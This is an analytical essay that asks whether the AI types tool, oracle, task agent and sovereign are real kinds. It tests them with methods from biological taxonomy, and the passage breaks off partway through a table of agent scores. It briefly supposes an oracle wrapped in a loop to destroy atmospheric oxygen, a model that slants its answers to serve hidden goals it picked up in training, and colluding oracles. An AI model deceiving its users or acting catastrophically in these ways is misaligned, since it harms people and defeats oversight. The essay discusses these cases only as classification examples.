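# Whether types of AI system are real kinds, tested by the methods of biological classification

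## What are tools, oracles, task agents and sovereigns?

People who write about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort advanced systems into four types. A tool works out information for a person to use. An oracle only answers questions. A task agent carries out a limited command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue broad and possibly long-range goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls the task agent a "genie". He was writing about machines far more capable than people, and he wanted to know which type their makers could best control.

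Authors now apply the same names to ordinary software. It is less clear whether the names mark differences among the systems or are only convenient for the people sorting them. Someone who knows that a lump of metal is copper can look up its melting point, density and conductivity, while knowing that a book is tall reveals little else about it. Biologists have argued for decades over which groups of animals are informative in the way copper is and which are only convenient. The methods they developed require only a collection of things with features and a history.

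### Where the names come from

The name "oracle" was in use by May 2011. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, credits it to Bostrom. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that warned of catastrophe from AI. He discussed his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the warning seriously. In the phone call and emails, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later made public, Karnofsky argued that a computer able to calculate the results of each possible action could report those results instead of acting on them.

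On 15 May he offered a picture of what he meant. The AI would work like Google Maps. The user states a goal, the program returns instructions for reaching it, the user adds a constraint or changes the destination, and the program revises its instructions. Google Maps doesn't drive the car. Three days later he wrote the design out as a few lines of mock code. The program derives a scoring rule U from the user's request. For each action a on a fixed list, it predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data D, scores that outcome, and keeps the winner:

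best action = the a with the highest U(prediction(a, D))

In his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents only by their final step. Both calculate which action scores highest, but a tool displays that action to the user, while an agent executes it.

Tallinn replied on 25 May 2011 with a classification from Bostrom's "upcoming book", in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. The list did not include tools. Karnofsky wrote back the next day that he had been thinking of his Google Maps system as a form of oracle. Tallinn suspected that this system was either a narrow program, safe only because it fell well short of human ability in some crucial respect, or "an oracle in disguise".

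By 2012 Karnofsky was insisting that tools were different from oracles. The oracles he had read about had drives of their own, and their makers had either confined them to a box or designed them to want to answer helpfully. His tool would have no wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, did not accept the new category. His *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) classifies the proposal under "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The two men classified the design differently even though they were discussing the same one, down to its mock code.

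In *Thinking inside the box*, published the same year, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the oracle its standard definition, an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one, though still potentially dangerous. Bostrom's 2014 book described four "castes", which now included the tool.

*Task-directed AGI*, a page from Arbital, an online reference work on the safety of advanced AI, gives a later name for Bostrom's genie. It describes an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) that follows a series of human orders. The two definitions differ slightly. Bostrom's genie carries out a high-level command and then waits. Arbital adds that each order must have limited scope, so that a bounded amount of effort completes it and more effort would gain nothing. For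 example, an AI told to paint one car pink is finished once the car is painted. A command to make the next century a happy one could fit Bostrom's definition, but the AI would have to work for a hundred years before waiting for another order.

### Four definitions, four criteria

The fullest set of everyday examples of all four types comes from *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, and from readers' comments on it.

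| Type | What decides membership | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Design intent: the makers did not set out to build something that pursues goals | Google Maps (Karnofsky) |
| Oracle | Output channel: answers and nothing else | Pocket calculator (Bostrom) |
| Task agent | Timing: it stops after each command and waits | Industrial robot (a reader of Grace's summary) |
| Sovereign | Breadth of goals, pursued without further orders | Automated trading system (the same reader) |

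None of these examples is superhuman in any general way, so the types do not depend on superhuman ability. Grace says that an AI that held an office job and never tried to take over the world would count as a sovereign, and tells her readers, "You would be a sovereign AI if you were artificial." The trading system is an awkward example of a sovereign because it acts without waiting for orders, but its goal is not broad. As Grace reports it, Bostrom's wording is that a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of *potentially* long-range objectives, and the word "potentially" makes this cover almost anything that runs by itself.

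The middle column of the table defines the four types of AI by different features, so a single system can belong to all of them. In the same way, a car can be red, diesel, rented and fast at once, whereas a car of a single colour can't be both red and green. An oracle is defined by its output, regardless of what goes on inside it. A tool is defined by what its designers meant to build, which is a fact about people. A task agent is defined by when it stops, and a sovereign by how far its goals reach.

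Google Maps fits more than one type. Karnofsky used it as the model of a tool, but it only answers questions about routes, so it also passes the test for an oracle. The reader who supplied the industrial robot listed GPS driving assistants as genies, presumably because they accept a destination, work toward it and then wait for another. The same reader called self-driving cars sovereigns, although they also take a destination from a passenger and wait for another after they arrive.

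Four yes-or-no criteria allow sixteen combinations, but the scheme has only four names, one for each criterion. A system could conceivably meet all four. Suppose its makers did not intend it to have goals, it only answers questions, and it runs only when somebody asks one, but it picked up far-reaching goals during training and slants its answers to serve them. It would meet the tool's criterion of design intent, the oracle's criterion of output, the task agent's criterion of waiting and the sovereign's criterion of broad goals. Safety researchers would want to know about those goals, but of the four labels, only "sovereign" would indicate them.

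Some authors have noticed that the output criterion doesn't settle whether an oracle has goals. *Oracle AI* describes a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, based on an older draft by Daniel Dewey, that divides oracles into agents whose goal is to give the requested information and systems with no goals. The systems with no goals include advisors (which work out what somebody ought to do), question-answerers, and predictors (which turn a body of data into probabilities for future data). Both groups only answer questions, but the one without goals looks very much like Karnofsky's tool.

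Classifications also differ in which types they place inside others, an inconsistency that would worry zoologists. Bostrom treats oracles and genies as separate types at the same level. Arbital's page on task-directed AGI lists the oracle as one of three subtypes of task agent, but Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, a list of classes matched to strategic scenarios, gives oracles and task agents separate entries. Grace classes oracles as a kind of tool, or as a kind of genie if they are agents under heavy constraint.

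Later texts use the names even more loosely. *Serious Games* (2025), a paper on how people and AI shape each other, uses "tool AI" to describe how people deploy a system, whatever its underlying technology, and gives GitHub Copilot and Grammarly as examples. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superhuman AI, uses the term for systems that lack at least one of autonomy, generality and high capability, such as an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but narrow. That bot closely resembles the trading system in the table, so nearly the same program counts as a tool in one text and a sovereign in another.

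The term "task agent" also needs care, because it has more than one sense. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) scores systems from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions, such as reasoning, perception and self-improvement, and names types according to the scores. It classes Microsoft's Copilot agents as "task agents" and Operator, an OpenAI system that carries out errands in a web browser, as a "complex agent". In the sense derived from Bostrom's genie, Operator is also a task agent, because it accepts an errand, carries it out and then waits.

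### Two axes and two concessions

Grace proposed two dimensions underlying Bostrom's castes. Goal-directedness is how much an AI acts according to a set of preferences, rather than reacting directly to stimuli or following rules whatever the consequences. Oversight is how much continuing say people have in what the AI does. A sovereign is high on goal-directedness and low on oversight, and a genie is high on both. A typical tool is low on goal-directedness and high on oversight, because a person is using it and making decisions all the time.

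That leaves a corner with little of either, and Grace had to invent a type to fill it, the "autonomous tool". Her example is a program that continuously reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books, without trying to bring about any particular outcome. She conceded that the castes "don't quite neatly fit" the axes. Tools appear in two places, and oracles belong with either the tools or the genies, depending on their internal workings.

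Her scheme allows comparisons that the four original criteria don't, because both of its axes apply to every system. But the axes may not be independent. Grace thinks goal-directedness and oversight are broadly substitutes, because the more a person directs a machine, the less the machine has to direct itself. She allows autonomous tools as an exception, but considers them plausible only for a limited range of tasks. If she is right, most systems lie along a single diagonal, from closely supervised systems with little goal-directedness to unsupervised systems with a lot of it. The types might be clusters on that diagonal, or they might equally be names for stretches of an even spread, much as "child" and "adult" divide a continuous range of ages.

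Bostrom granted that the line between genies and sovereigns is fine. A participant in the comments under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* illustrates this with a genie that consults a person whenever it needs an instruction. He then modifies it to consult the person only occasionally, and otherwise to predict what instruction the person would have given and carry that out. Let p be the chance of a real consultation. The machine is an ordinary genie when p = 1, but when p = 0 it acts indefinitely on its own guesses, with nobody instructing it. p can take any value in between, and there is no obvious value at which the machine stops being a genie.

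The two participants disagree about what this means for safety. One thinks a cautious genie, which checks its plans with people, is very plausibly much easier to build safely than a sovereign that decides for itself what is good in the long run. The other thinks asking people in person adds little safety and has large drawbacks. The first suspects that the second divides up the possible AIs differently, so that the genie and the sovereign "are not natural clusters to you". The modified genie doesn't prove that the first participant is wrong to see clusters. Even if there is a continuous path between two designs, nearly everyone might still build at one end or the other. We would need evidence about actual systems to know whether they do.

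Bostrom's other concession is that each caste could more or less emulate the rest, so that they do not differ in ultimate capability. It isn't hard to see how. A person who asks an oracle for the best next step, takes the step and asks again has something close to a genie. A sovereign whose only aim is to answer questions well behaves as an oracle. Tallinn had described a nastier case in 2011, a trivial "master" program that keeps asking an oracle which packets of data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. When he asked whether a simple loop of this sort would turn the Google Maps system into a genie or a sovereign, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". (Whether people would in fact add the loop, and so whether tools tend to become agents, is a separate dispute.)

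According to Bostrom, the castes represent different approaches to the control problem, which is how to make sure that a very capable AI does what its makers want. Grace hesitated to accept even this, finding the castes related to these approaches but not straightforwardly defined by them.

The second concession rules out capability as what members of a type have in common, but the types could still be real if their members share something else, such as the ways in which they fail. A diesel engine and an electric motor can move the same truck, but a mechanic still has good reason to tell them apart, because they wear out differently and need different care. The admission that only a fine line separates genies from sovereigns is more serious, because it raises the possibility that there is no gap between the two types.

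### Carving nature at its joints

Philosophers have long illustrated the difference between copper and tall books with an image from Plato's *Phaedrus*. In the translation quoted in *Plato's joints* (2008), Socrates recommends that we "cut up each kind according to its species along its natural joints" and avoid splintering the parts as a bad butcher might. An animal's joints exist before the butcher cuts, and a butcher who misses them gets pieces that correspond to nothing in the animal. Likewise, a classification that carves nature at its joints is a discovery of divisions that already exist, while any other classification is at best convenient.

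The image doesn't explain what a joint is. In *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, an introduction to the philosophical debate, Slater and Borghini argue that similarity isn't enough to make a group a real kind, and that perfect similarity isn't required. A factory can make perfect copies of a widget, but few people would say that this makes the widgets a natural kind. Tigers plausibly are one, though no two tigers are exactly alike. The similarity has to be of the right sort, and one way to find out which sort is to look at how scientists use kinds to make inferences. Calling something water implies a freezing point, a boiling point and a set of chemical reactions, all of which go together. Philosophers call a category projectible when what people learn from some of its members can be expected of the rest.

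A real kind is a group whose members share more than the property used to pick them out, for a reason we can state. For copper, that reason is the structure of the atom. The reason needn't be a single hidden essence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* entry notes that some philosophers instead make membership depend on a cluster of properties or on a relationship, which is a more promising model for anything as varied as software.

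People make AI systems, but that doesn't rule out their types being natural kinds. Slater and Borghini quote the philosopher Joseph LaPorte, whose examples include diamonds grown in a laboratory and technetium, an element that chemists synthesized. Both belong to natural kinds, whereas mud and dust, which occur without human help, do not.

Agreement among observers is weaker evidence that a grouping is real than it looks. The biologist Ernst Mayr was impressed that people in the mountains of New Guinea recognized the same species as Western zoologists did. Slater and Borghini contrast this with the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg's warning that even very wide agreement might reflect a shared human way of seeing. The four AI types lack even the kind of support Mayr described, because his observers had reached the same groups independently. Tallinn got the genie and the sovereign from Bostrom,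 and Arbital also cites Bostrom for them, so their agreement is mostly evidence of Bostrom's influence.

### Three ways to sort animals

In the last century, biologists split into three schools over how to group living things. They disagree, for example, about how to classify whales, fish and reptiles.

Phenetics classifies organisms by overall similarity. The pheneticist scores each organism on a large number of characters, which are features on which organisms can differ, and a computer groups those with the most similar scores. Early pheneticists hoped this would keep theory out of classification. The method's weakness is that it depends on the choice of characters, which the philosopher of biology John Wilkins (2008), in *“Class” war*, calls arbitrary. Whales group with fish when animals are scored on outline, fins and habitat, but with mammals once lungs, milk and ear bones are added.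 Phenetics groups lizards and crocodiles together as reptiles, well apart from birds, because both are scaly, cold-blooded and sprawling.

Cladistics is classification by descent. It accepts only clades, which are groups consisting of an ancestor and all of its descendants. Whales are mammals because of their ancestry, and Wilkins points out that they would still be mammals if they lost their milk glands and began to bear their young in egg sacs. "Fish" is not a clade, because a tuna is more closely related to a whale than to a shark, and any ancestor that all fish share is also an ancestor of whales. "Reptiles" is not a clade either when it leaves out birds, because crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. Cladists call a group paraphyletic if it contains an ancestor but only some of its descendants. A group made up of sharks, tuna and dolphins is even worse, because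 it is based on a shape that arose separately in different lineages. Biologists call this convergence, and a group based on it is polyphyletic.

Evolutionary taxonomy, Mayr's own school, tries to combine the two. It starts with the family tree but also considers how much each branch has changed. Mayr gave birds their own group because they had changed so much, and left crocodiles with the reptiles, although he knew that birds and crocodiles were close relatives. Whales stay with the mammals because of their ancestry. This approach keeps the familiar groups, but taxonomists have to judge how much change is enough to justify a separate group.

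Wilkins thinks the drawbacks of Mayr's method outweigh its benefits. In *Two kinds of natural classification, and hybrid classifications* (2010), he argues that it mixes facts about history with facts about what strikes an observer, and that people who use the mixture will mistake the second for the first. One of his readers objected that sharks, tuna and dolphins have similar shapes because all three are large predators that live in water. This is a good objection, and it applies more strongly to machines than to animals, because engineers build software to do particular jobs. Two systems with no common origin may resemble each other because they do the same job.

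### Three tests

This dispute suggests three tests for the four types of AI. The first is whether systems form separate clusters. A researcher who scored many systems on many traits would have to find dense groups with gaps between them, and those groups would have to match tools, oracles, task agents and sovereigns. If the systems were spread evenly, the types would fail the test, even if the four names covered every system.

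Another test is whether the types follow descent. AI systems have ancestors of a sort, since developers build new systems from old ones. Sovereigns pass if they consist of one ancestral system and all its descendants. They fail if they appear separately in unrelated lines, or if half of a sovereign's descendants are tools. This test shouldn't be confused with the clustering test, since reptiles cluster well enough on the usual characters but don't include all the descendants of their common ancestor.

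The remaining test is whether membership in a type predicts further properties. If we know that a system is an oracle, we know that it answers questions. The test is whether we can also predict other things about it, such as how it will behave under pressure or how it will fail. Wilkins points out that knowing an animal is a whale tells us a great deal about its skeleton, hearing and reproductive organs. We learn much less from knowing that an animal belongs to a group the biologist Julian Huxley once proposed, which contains all warm-blooded animals. Such animals do eat much more for their size than cold-blooded ones, and nearly all have fur, feathers or fat against the cold, so Wilkins overstates the point in saying that membership tells us an animal has warm blood "and nothing else". Since a category may support only a few predictions, the test has to establish how much each AI label predicts,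 and about what.

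## What is being classified: a model, a system or a way of using it?

All three tests start from a list of things to sort. A zoologist can usually list individual animals, but with AI it is harder to say what counts as one item. Suppose a company trains a model, offers it to the public in a chat window, and sells it to programmers as an assistant that edits their files. The company has one model, two products and perhaps millions of conversations a day. Anyone counting how many of its AIs are oracles must first choose a unit of classification, meaning the sort of thing being grouped.

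People who use the four types rarely say whether they are classifying a model, a system or a way of using it. Karnofsky did for Google Maps, which he defined as "the complete software package including the display of the map itself" in a 2012 essay, partly reprinted in the LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His tool was therefore a finished product. The choice of unit made little difference in 2012, when most programs did one job. It matters more now that a single trained model can be used in many products.

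### Models, systems and uses

The European Union's AI Act places different duties on providers of AI models and providers of AI systems, but doesn't make clear where a model ends and a system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues try to separate the two. They screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for definitions. Most of the official definitions went back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization whose own use of "model" shifted between 2019 and 2024.

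Under one proposal for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture specifies how to calculate with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Standing instructions, a searchable store of documents, and an agent's memory and tools are part of the system, while a small trained add-on that adjusts the weights is part of the model.

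This distinction can separate changes that have the same effect. A firm that wants its chatbot to decline legal questions could add a sentence to the standing instructions, which would leave the model unchanged, or train an add-on, which would change the model. Customers might never notice which method the firm had used.

Sun and colleagues treat the capacity to act as a property of the system. When an AI plays a game, the model produces a probability for each move, and the software around it makes the move. A Shanghai court made a similar distinction in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that components they had added elicited the material.

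The paper does not claim that the boundary between a model and what surrounds it is a natural division, and would have it revised or abandoned if it stopped matching real differences in who controls what. The boundary is still useful because engineers can copy a model's weights from one product to another without altering them, and so can hold the model constant while everything around it varies.

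The four types also require a smaller unit, the single use (one run of a system on one request), because what a system does depends partly on the request.

### The same weights in two jobs

Suppose somebody asks in the chat window why a program is slow. The system passes the question and its standing instructions to the model, and prints the reply. The system can do nothing else, so it meets the definition of an oracle. It is probably also a tool, depending on what its makers intended.

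A programmer then connects the same weights to a coding system that has a command line, access to her files and a place to keep notes. She asks it to make the program twice as fast without breaking any of its tests. Over several hours the system rewrites functions, runs the tests, undoes the changes that fail, then stops and reports. It has behaved as a task agent, because it carried out a limited command and is waiting for the next.

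In both jobs, the model takes in text and produces more text. The chat system's software displays that text, while the coding system's software checks it for commands, runs any it finds, and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the model produces a final report or the system reaches a limit. Karnofsky's distinction between displaying the best action and executing it therefore depends on code outside the weights.

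| What goes into the groups | Type it receives |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | None |
| The chat system | Oracle, and probably tool |
| The coding system | Depends on the request |
| One run: "make this program twice as fast" | Task agent |
| One run: "explain this function" | Behaves like an oracle, though it could do more |
| One run: "keep my online shop profitable from now on" | Close to a sovereign |

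If a model's weights count as an oracle because they only produce text, then so do the weights of every other language model, including the one in the coding system, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote of a "tool mode" and an "agent mode". His example was Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson was in agent mode on the show, where it spoke its answers. It could also display its top candidate answers, each with a score, and leave the choice to a person. People can switch a program's mode, so "tool mode" sorts the uses of Watson, or at most the ways of setting it up, and doesn't put Watson in a different group from other programs.

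The types don't all apply to the same unit, however. "Does nothing but answer questions" is most naturally a claim about a system, because it rules out any other output. A coding system that explains one function hasn't become an oracle, since it could delete the file on the next request. The difference between a task agent and a sovereign depends more on the order given, although designers can settle it for the whole system, for example by putting a time limit on every run.

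Goals are a difficult case because training may leave a model with lasting dispositions that are stored in its weights. If a model had acquired far-reaching goals, it would have them in both the chat window and the coding system, and only its opportunities to act on them would differ. Those goals would be an important fact about the model, but they would satisfy only half the definition of a sovereign, which also has to act in the world on its own. Even a thorough inspection of the weights would not reveal whether somebody had connected the model to a command line.

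### Caterpillars and castes

Zoologists have a similar problem with animals that change form. A caterpillar crawls and chews leaves, while the butterfly it becomes flies and sips nectar, so anyone who classified them by mouthparts, diet and movement would put them in different groups. The German entomologist Willi Hennig, who founded cladistics, observed that the same individual would take different places in most classifications at different times. He therefore took as his basic unit the organism "during a certain, theoretically infinitely small, period of its life", which he called a semaphoront.

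Sharma, Clouse and Wheeler (2016), in *Hennig's semaphoront concept and the use of ontogenetic stages in phylogenetic reconstruction*, explain that development links semaphoronts into individuals, and reproduction links individuals into species. Only the relations among species form a branching tree, so Hennig did not mean that caterpillars were a group of their own on the tree of life. Sharma and colleagues were objecting to studies that had entered life stages in a tree as if they were separate species.

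Sharma and colleagues use humans as an example. If each life stage were scored separately on its visible features, a fertilized egg would probably group with single-celled organisms. The embryo would group with other vertebrate embryos, and the adult with primates. Our species would then appear in several places, and the diagram couldn't show which species is our closest relative. They recommend giving each species a single row of data, with features from as many life stages as possible.

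Naturalists have made this mistake. They once classified some larvae as species of worms, as Tremblay (2013) notes in *Nicolai Hartmann and the Metaphysical Foundation of Phylogenetic Systematics*. In a more recent case, *Deep-sea mystery solved* (Johnson, Paxton and colleagues, 2009) used anatomy and DNA to unite three supposed families of fish. One family had consisted of the larvae of deep-sea whalefishes and another of the males, according to *Four new species of the whalefish genus Gyrinomimus Parr, 1934*.

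The same error is easy to make with AI. Numerical profiles of AI agents describe deployed systems, whereas model family trees link sets of weights, so a researcher can't simply combine the two kinds of data. If a researcher entered the chat and coding versions of a dozen models separately in one tree, the chat versions might well group together regardless of their weights, because they share features that come from the chat window.

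But one model can do both jobs at once, while an insect can't be a caterpillar and a butterfly at the same time. Ants are a closer match in this respect. *DNA methylation and expression of the egfr gene* describes how the same genotype in ants, bees and wasps can produce either a large, fertile queen or a small, usually sterile worker. The outcome typically depends on food or on social cues, such as whether a queen is present, but genes can still matter. In *Static allometries of caste-associated traits vary with genotype but not environment*, Piekarski, Valdés-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found that genetic differences among clonal raider ants affected both body size and the relationship between size and caste features.

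Biologists call queens and workers castes, and they don't treat workers as a taxon, a named group on the tree of life. A worker's mother is a queen, and some of her sisters may be queens too. The category is still informative, because anyone who knows that an ant is a worker can expect it to be small, probably sterile and busy maintaining the colony. Biologists can also explain why these features go together, so workers are a good candidate for a real kind even though they aren't a clade.

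Bostrom may have called his types "castes" only to say that they have different roles. But if oracles and task agents are castes in the biological sense, it doesn't count against them that both can come from the same weights, or that a sovereign's successors might include tools. Such facts would show that the types are not lines of descent, but nobody claims that queens and workers are either. The types would still need a cause that makes many features change together, like the developmental switch in ants. Adding a command line and a loop to a model does change several things at once, since the system can then delete files, run for hours and build on its own mistakes. It remains to be shown that anything less obvious comes with these changes, as sterility comes with small size in ants.

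The parallel with ant castes is also imperfect, because an ant's caste is generally settled while it is a larva, whereas a coding system can change type with the next request. This change is more like that of a honeybee worker, which stays in the same caste but nurses larvae when young and forages when older, an example from *Contribution of Epigenetic Mechanisms in the Regulation of Environmentally-Induced Polyphenism in Insects*.

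Some ants do change role as adults. *Polyphenism* describes the Indian jumping ant, whose workers can begin to reproduce if the queen dies. The pattern of chemical marks on such an ant's DNA remains closer to a worker's, but her gene activity is closer to a queen's. A biologist comparing the marks would therefore classify her differently from one comparing gene activity.

### When is an updated system still the same system?

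Companies often replace the model behind a product and keep the product's name. If the unit of classification is the system, anyone classifying systems has to decide whether the product is still the same system after the change. Ferrario (2025) offers a rule for deciding this in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which defends the view that AI systems belong to real kinds.

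The traditional view, which he traces to Aristotle, is that artifacts don't. Living things begin, persist and die according to laws of nature. A chair has only the function that people gave it, and that function doesn't determine what the chair is made of. It isn't clear that a folded chair, which nobody can sit on, still counts as a chair. It also isn't clear when an artifact survives being taken apart, rebuilt or given new pieces. The one clear rule would be that an artifact lasts only as long as it keeps exactly the same parts, but then a bicycle would cease to exist when it got a new tyre.

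In this debate, a kind is "real" if there are clear rules for when two members are the same thing and when a member has survived a change. Copper meets a different standard, that of shared properties, and a group could meet either standard without meeting the other.

Ferrario builds on "function+", Carrara and Vermaas's reply to the traditional view. In this approach, two artifacts belong to the same kind if they have the same function. To be the same artifact within that kind, they must also share an operating principle (how their parts work together) and a normal configuration (how those parts are usually arranged). An airplane and a rocket both belong to a kind we could call flying artifacts, but they fly on different principles.

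AI systems don't fit this scheme neatly, because engineers can build a spam filter in many ways and no arrangement is standard. Ferrario therefore replaces the operating principle with a list of commitments that the system has to keep, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%". He calls the list a trustworthiness profile. A function τ(t) measures how well the system keeps its commitments at time t. A system x at time t₁ is the same system at time t₂ if and only if

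- it performs the same technical function at both times,
- it has the same trustworthiness profile at both times, and
- τ(t₁) = τ(t₂).

In his simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment. The score τ is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 when it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that.

Suppose the coding system has to solve at least 90% of a fixed set of programming problems. Its old model solves 92% and the replacement solves 97%. Both score 1, so it is still the same system, even though all its weights have changed. If its makers had used the percentage as τ, the score would have risen from 92 to 97, and the improvement would have made it a new system. Now suppose they keep the old weights and add a commitment that the system will ask before deleting files. The profile has changed, so this is a new system with the same model.

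An update could also turn a tool into an agent. Suppose the coding system used to display its edits for the programmer to apply, and now applies them itself. It is still the same system if its function is "to generate edits from a request" and its commitments concern only accuracy, but it is a new system of a different kind if its function is "to generate and apply edits". Ferrario allows a function to be described at any level of detail, with each finer description picking out a narrower kind within the last. His criterion doesn't determine which level is right, so it can't settle whether the change from tool to agent is a change of kind.

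His rule is also in some tension with one of his examples, a fitness app that declines because of a bug. Its engineers replace the model, keep the commitments and restore the original score. The three conditions compare the app only before the decline and after the repair, so by those conditions the repaired app is the same system as the original. But Ferrario says that the original did not persist, and likens such cases to a watch that somebody takes apart and reassembles, which he regards as a new watch. To get that result, he needs a further condition, that the system keeps working continuously in between. He mentions a continuous path, but not as one of the three conditions.

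Ferrario's parcel-sorting machines are a harder case. Two of them use different models and differ in design and maintenance costs, but they have the same function, commitments and score, so by his criterion they are identical as sorting robots. The managers in his example find this hard to accept, with good reason, because they still have two machines to maintain and can infer little about the cost of one from the cost of the other. Even if Ferrario has shown that AI systems belong to real kinds in his sense, the members of those kinds may have little in common beyond doing the same job equally well.

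### What if there is no single thing to classify?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that advanced AI will come in distinct units, as animals do, and argues that people should think about services rather than systems. A service is a task performed for a client, and a large service uses many smaller ones. An aircraft-design service, for example, might use others to interpret the customer's request, propose designs, criticize them and run tests. Drexler describes the general ability to produce new services as "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality".

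His objection applies directly to borrowing methods from biology. The first of several assumptions about advanced AI that he considers tacitly biological is that such systems exist as individuals rather than as coordinated components. Animals are distinct organisms that learn from their own experience and have to exist continuously, whereas software can learn from data pooled across many copies, run only when needed, and be copied by downloading a file. Someone who asks whether the whole arrangement is an oracle or a sovereign may be treating a division of labour as a single individual.

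This is a good reason to doubt that any one unit is right for every purpose, but not to doubt that there are units, since Drexler's account supplies some. Each service has a client, an interface and a task. He describes machine translation as a bounded job that turns one text into another, which makes it easy to identify and score. He also treats agents as one class of product that provides services and has a section on preventing superintelligent oracles from colluding, so he still finds at least two of the type names useful. The definitions from Sun and colleagues also allow one system to contain another. Hennig's semaphoront shows that biological classification can work with units smaller than a whole organism.

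Since 2019, models have become less specialized than Drexler's account suggests. He expected that developers would, or easily could, provide services such as translation and theorem proving through substantially distinct systems, but they now use a single set of weights to translate, write code and hold conversations. Individual models are now easier to identify, but the four types fit them less well than they fit systems or ways of using them.

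Anyone classifying nested systems has to choose a level and score each system on its own inputs and outputs, because the type of the whole doesn't follow from the types of its parts. Drexler argues that a system made of rational agents need not behave as one agent. Conversely, Tallinn's "master" program illustrates how a trivial loop around an oracle can produce something that acts. If a company ran a hundred question-answering programs inside one system that carries out errands, a census of its AIs would count one task agent, a hundred oracles, or both, depending on the level chosen.

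## Do the types appear when systems are grouped by similarity?

Anyone classifying deployed systems, rather than models or single uses, still has to choose which features to compare. The pheneticists, who grouped organisms by overall similarity, used a procedure that left as little as possible to the taxonomist's judgment. No published study seems to have applied it to tools, oracles, task agents and sovereigns. A table of scores published in 2025 has enough data to try it on four well-known systems, but problems arise as soon as the clustering starts.

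### Sokal and Sneath's procedure

Phenetics began with people who came to taxonomy from outside and couldn't follow how its experts reached their conclusions. One was Peter Sneath, a doctor in London who was studying a little-known genus of bacteria and wanted to know how many species it contained. Sneath (1986) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he read the theory and found "very little logic in how classifications were made". Another was Robert Sokal, a biologist at the University of Kansas trained in statistics. *Well-Structured Biology* (Sterner, 2014) describes how Sokal bet his colleagues over lunch that he could classify organisms better with mathematics than they could by the traditional approach. One of them, the bee specialist Charles Michener, gave him data on 122 characters of 98 species. Sokal's classification was slightly better than Michener's own, and the two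 published it together.

Sokal and Sneath set out their joint method in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963). The taxonomist selects specimens, measures their characters, codes the measurements as a table of numbers, calculates how similar each pair of specimens is, and clusters the most similar. Two further stages extract information from the clusters and use it to identify new specimens. Each stage uses only the results of the previous one. A taxonomist who dislikes the groups may start again with different characters, but may not go back and adjust individual ones. Earlier practice was much looser. The paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson published a list of steps in 1961 but expected taxonomists to work through them with plenty of "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking".

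Sokal and Sneath called the things in the table "operational taxonomic units". They chose a neutral name because the procedure is the same whether the units are varieties, species or genera. They also thought the method would work on things other than organisms, so using it on software is consistent with their intentions.

They accepted any character that was not logically redundant, and they weighted all characters equally. Sneath's reason for equal weights was that an attribute seems important to a taxonomist because many others are correlated with it. Lungs, for example, seem more important than coat colour because so many other characters go with having them. If the table includes enough of those other characters, the animals with lungs will group together without any extra weight on lungs.

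There are several ways to turn the table into distances. The simplest is to take the difference between two units on each character and add up the differences:

d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₖ − yₖ|

Average linkage, also known as UPGMA (the unweighted pair-group method with arithmetic mean), can then cluster the units. It joins the two nearest units into a group, then keeps joining the nearest pair of units or groups until everything is in one group. The distance from a group to another unit or group is the average of the distances between their members. The result is a tree in which the height of each join is the distance between the two units or groups joined.

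### Four systems on four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) assigned the scores in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* to help regulators match rules to the properties of different AI agents. They drew four properties from seven computer science definitions of an agent and gave each property a scale from 0 to 5.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, on a scale from 0 to 5 that they adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. A system at 0 can act only as its user dictates, a system at 3 does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions, and a system at 5 needs no oversight.

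Efficacy is a system's power to change its environment. The score depends on how much impact the system has and on whether the environment is simulated, "mediated" (people have to carry out whatever the system suggests), or physical. A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. A small impact in a simulation scores 1, and each step up in impact or from simulated to mediated to physical adds a point.

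Goal complexity ranges from no goal, to pursuing a single goal directly (1), to breaking a goal into subgoals (3), to generating new goals without limit (5). Generality ranges from no ability in any domain, to mastery of one task (1), to mastery of several different domains (3), to mastery of every cognitive task people can do (5).

| | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
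|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

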